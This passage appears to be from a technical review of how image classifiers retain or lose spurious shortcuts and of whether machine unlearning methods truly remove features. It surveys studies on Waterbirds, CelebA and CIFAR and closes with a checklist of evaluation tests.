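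Lu and Ji extended their experiments to skin lesions, adding date stamps mostly to training images of melanoma. Amplifying the date-stamp direction cut the worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining by 31.8 points. This and the CelebA result cast doubt on whether last-layer retraining reliably decouples the shortcut.

### A very low baseline

Lu and Ji's ERM result on Waterbirds, 11.8%, is far below the 72.6% that Li and colleagues list, and their JTT and group DRO results are also at least 27 points lower than Li and colleagues'. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% for ERM, but only 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% when they stopped training early. Lu and Ji may therefore have stopped training well before their networks fitted the minority images.

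All four adapted methods beat this baseline, but even the best, at 38.9%, is far below ordinary ERM in those other studies. We can learn little from these results about how easily the shortcut could be restored after using well-tuned versions of the same methods.

A low starting point also limits how far worst-group accuracy can fall. Lu and Ji treat a fall of more than 15 points as substantial, but an ERM network that starts at 11.8% cannot fall that far, even though it clearly relies on the background. The rise of 35.9 points in its conflict shortcut rate is more informative.

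### How much depends on the settings

Amplifying random directions barely changed worst-group accuracy, but this is a weak control because a random direction among 2,048 dimensions captures very little of the variation between images. Amplifying the direction that separates the labels is a better control. On Waterbirds, it lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 18.0 points, compared with 16.5 for ART, but raised the conflict shortcut rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 35.5 for ART. A fall in worst-group accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a shortcut has returned.

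The result also depends on how much of the label direction the test removes in its first step and on the strength of the amplification, so a claim that a network passed means little without both settings. On CelebA, the average fall was 38.7 points when Lu and Ji removed none of the label direction and 1.9 points when they removed all of it. In skewed data the class averages also differ in the spurious attribute, so removing the label direction also removes part of the shortcut. With the amplification strength set to $\beta = 0.25$, the average fall on CelebA was only 4.2 points.

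Lu and Ji also repaired the network trained with adapted NegGrad+ by retraining its last layer on both ordinary and amplified activations. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy on ordinary images rose from 70.6% to 79.2%, and amplification now lowered it by 4.4 points instead of 36.2. On CelebA, the repaired network also resisted amplification, but its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.8% to 50.6%. The earlier layers did not change, so a probe could still read the attribute in both cases.

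### When a silent output hides a signal

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough to trace every feature. The network compresses 16 inputs into four numbers and then reconstructs the inputs from them. The researchers placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions in the compressed space, then trained the network to keep its output for B close to zero without changing the compression layer.

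Each output adds a bias to a weighted sum and replaces negative totals with zero. Training had pushed B's total below zero, so its output was zero. Restoring B's earlier bias, a single number, raised the AUROC for detecting B from 0.505, roughly chance, to 0.815. With about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, so the recovery was partial.

Another repair increased the output without recovering the feature. Suppose B alone gives a total of $0.8 - 1.2 = -0.4$. A points the other way, so A alone gives $-0.8 - 1.2 = -2.0$. If we take absolute values instead of replacing negatives with zero, the output for B is 0.4 when only B is present and 2.0 when only A is. In the experiment, this repair gave an AUROC of 0.159, much worse than guessing. A restoration test therefore has to include inputs without the feature.

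When Samanta and colleagues let the compressing layer train as well, the weights that carried B into the compressed space shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. The AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.867 to 0.511, which is close to chance. That does not show that the information is gone, because a probe built from decision trees, which can use nonlinear patterns, still reached 0.722. Adding a small amount of noise to the compressed numbers reduced this to 0.502.

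Training only the other 15 outputs weakened B almost as much. In this network, B is independent of the other features, so any trace of it disturbs their reconstruction. For fixed decoding weights, the researchers show that this adds

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^{T}Hv$$

to the loss, where $v$ is the direction that carries B, $\sigma_B^2$ is B's variance, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Gradient descent then shrinks the parts of $v$ that affect those outputs. The same may happen to a noise feature in a classifier, but further training on skewed data could strengthen a shortcut.

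Ordinary tests of data unlearning can miss this kind of suppression. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* that lowering the bias for a forgotten class can be enough to satisfy the usual measures.

A restoration test can also wrongly suggest that a feature was only suppressed. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 ways of making an image network forget a class. They identified internal features specific to the class and pushed them towards, and well past, their values in the original network. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer, even in a network whose final training had included no birds. That network had been pretrained on a large image collection and had probably already learned what birds look like. Accuracy stayed at 0%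 throughout only with a method that resets whole layers. If there is no retrained network for comparison, a successful restoration may show only what the network learned in pretraining or how far the features were pushed.

### When the network forgets the shortcut instead

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, tried to make networks forget a whole class after training on skewed data. They used NegGrad, a form of gradient ascent, and found it hard to make the networks forget images whose background matched the class. Accuracy on images of the class with conflicting backgrounds rose during unlearning, although the networks were supposed to forget those too. A linear probe for the spurious attribute also became less accurate. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the networks were dropping the shortcut instead of the class, and call this "shortcut unlearning".

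This would be a welcome side effect for someone who wanted to remove the shortcut, but their final results show that much of it remained. On a balanced Waterbirds test set, the network's accuracy on the forgotten class was 45.2% in one background group and 1.8% in the other. In the training results, accuracy on the class was 35.0% overall and 36.4% in the better group, so the better group must be the majority, whose background matches the class. If the same holds for the test set, the network still recognised many birds on their usual background and almost none on the other.

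The proposed remedy, CUPID, first estimates which images depend most on the core feature, without using attribute labels. It takes a small step in parameter space in the direction that raises an image's loss and records how much the loss rises. Images with the usual background tend to show little change, so CUPID selects the 5% with the largest rises. It then updates the parameters that matter most for those images separately from the rest. On the Waterbirds test set, this reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 6.0%, with a 12.1-point gap between the groups, compared with 23.5% and 43.4 points for NegGrad.

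### When removal requires learning something new

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich proved in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (November 2026) that a network retrained after deleting a very small share of the data can learn a feature that the original network never had. Retraining is the usual standard for data unlearning, but removing features from the original network cannot reproduce that result.

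The construction has a shortcut and an XOR feature. Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random values of $\pm1$, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of examples to delete.

| Examples | Share of data | Label $y$ | Shortcut | XOR inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | $1-\varepsilon$ | $z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(z_1, z_2)$ |
| Deleted | $\varepsilon$ | $-z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,(z_1, z_2)$ |

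The shortcut always gives the right label. The product $z_1z_2$ gives the right label for the kept examples and the wrong one for the deleted examples. The network is

$$f = a\,s + \tfrac12 (u\cdot\tilde z)^2 - \tfrac12 (v\cdot\tilde z)^2,$$

where $s$ is the shortcut, $\tilde z$ contains the XOR inputs, and the two squares together can represent $z_1z_2$.

In the full dataset, the kept examples push the network towards XOR and the deleted ones push it away, each with a force proportional to $\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)$. These forces cancel exactly, so the network learns only the shortcut. Without the deleted examples, nothing pushes the network away from XOR, and XOR's strength eventually grows exponentially faster than the shortcut's. The shortcut's weight also keeps growing, so retraining makes the shortcut negligible next to XOR without removing it.

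Two common unlearning methods do not easily make this change:

- **Random relabelling** trains the original network on the deleted examples with random labels. The strength of the shortcut relative to XOR tends to $(1-\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$, which is 9.5 when $\varepsilon$ is 5% and 49.5 when it is 1%. Training on the kept examples at the same time does not change this limit.
- **Gradient ascent** on the deleted examples does eventually reach the same balance as retraining. If the shortcut is strong or the XOR weights start out small, it takes nearly as long as retraining.

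The construction needs an exact cancellation, and at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the XOR inputs of the deleted examples are about ten times as large as those of the kept ones. The construction proves that such cases exist but does not show how common they are.

Dolgova and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. They removed 20 of the 100 classes and compared each method with retraining. To compare features, they found the main patterns in the activations of 20 retrained networks and measured how many were missing after unlearning. They also froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognise 102 kinds of flowers.

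| Network | Accuracy on deleted images | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images | Missing features, flowers | Accuracy, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.099 | 85.5% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
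| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 65.4% | 0.151 | 78.0% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Influence unlearning hardly changed the network, so the network kept its useful features but forgot nothing. Representation unlearning came closest to retraining on the standard accuracy measures, but its features for the deleted images differed most from those of the retrained networks. With SalUn, putting back the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not, which suggests that the missing features caused much of the loss.

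In a further test, closer to removing a shortcut, the researchers deleted images of sea animals with blue borders and images of plants with green borders, which together made up 4.64% of the training set. Again, the unlearning methods did not reproduce the features that the retrained model had learned.

### When suppression is enough

Suppression can be enough if nobody will train the network again and the tests cover shortcuts as strong as those that appear in use. Complete removal may even be undesirable. A bird classifier should ignore the background, but someone may also want to use its features to classify landscapes.

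Further training can undo suppression. Suppose two networks both have last-layer weights of $(1, 0)$, but only the first still represents the background. A training step on a waterbird on water, $(1, 1)$, changes the first network's weights to $(1+\eta, \eta)$. In the second network, the background value is always zero, so the new weights are $(1+\eta, 0)$. The networks gave identical answers before the step, but now only the first uses the background. Dolgova and colleagues prove more generally that the disagreement after one step depends on how differently the two networks represent the images.

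Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, measured the effect on CelebA. A network trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When they froze all but its last layer and trained a new last layer on the original skewed data, worst-group accuracy dropped to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% they got by starting from an ERM network. A probe could still identify gender with 92.5% accuracy.

Deng and colleagues then added a training penalty that pulls the average features of men and women with the same hair colour together. A new last layer then reached 64.1%, and the probe's accuracy fell to 72.2%, so the penalty made the network more resistant to retraining but did not erase gender. They stress that neither test proves that the original last layer used gender. The remaining gender information may not matter in a finished classifier, but it is a serious weakness in a network that other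 people will adapt to new tasks.

Suppression is also inadequate when the attribute itself is sensitive, because anyone with access to the activations can train a probe.

### A checklist

Fixed thresholds don't work well, as with the 15-point guide for a network that starts at 11.8%. It is safer to compare the edited network with a control that starts from the same pretrained model and trains on balanced data, and to repeat both the edit and the control training with several random seeds. Chance correlations have no labelled attribute, but planted noise can serve as one.

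| Test | When it matters | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Measure worst-group accuracy and the conflict shortcut rate on data that reverse the training correlation | Always | The network makes clearly more errors on conflicting images than on others, and the gap is larger than the control's |
| Swap the suspected feature in ordinary images | Always | The answer changes more often than the control's |
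| Measure average accuracy on ordinary images | Always | Accuracy falls well below the control's, even if all groups do equally badly |
| Amplify the feature inside the network at several strengths, and repeat with the label direction and with shuffled attribute labels | The feature may be stronger in use than in the test data | The conflict shortcut rate rises clearly more than in the control and more than with the other directions |
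| Freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer on the skewed data | Other people will reuse the features | Worst-group accuracy returns to roughly the ERM level |
| Fine-tune the whole network briefly on ordinary training data | Training will continue | The conflict shortcut rate rises faster than the control's |
| Train a new last layer for an unrelated task | Other people will reuse the features | Accuracy is clearly lower than with the control's features |
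| Train linear and nonlinear probes within each class | The attribute is sensitive | Either probe does better than always guessing the more common value |
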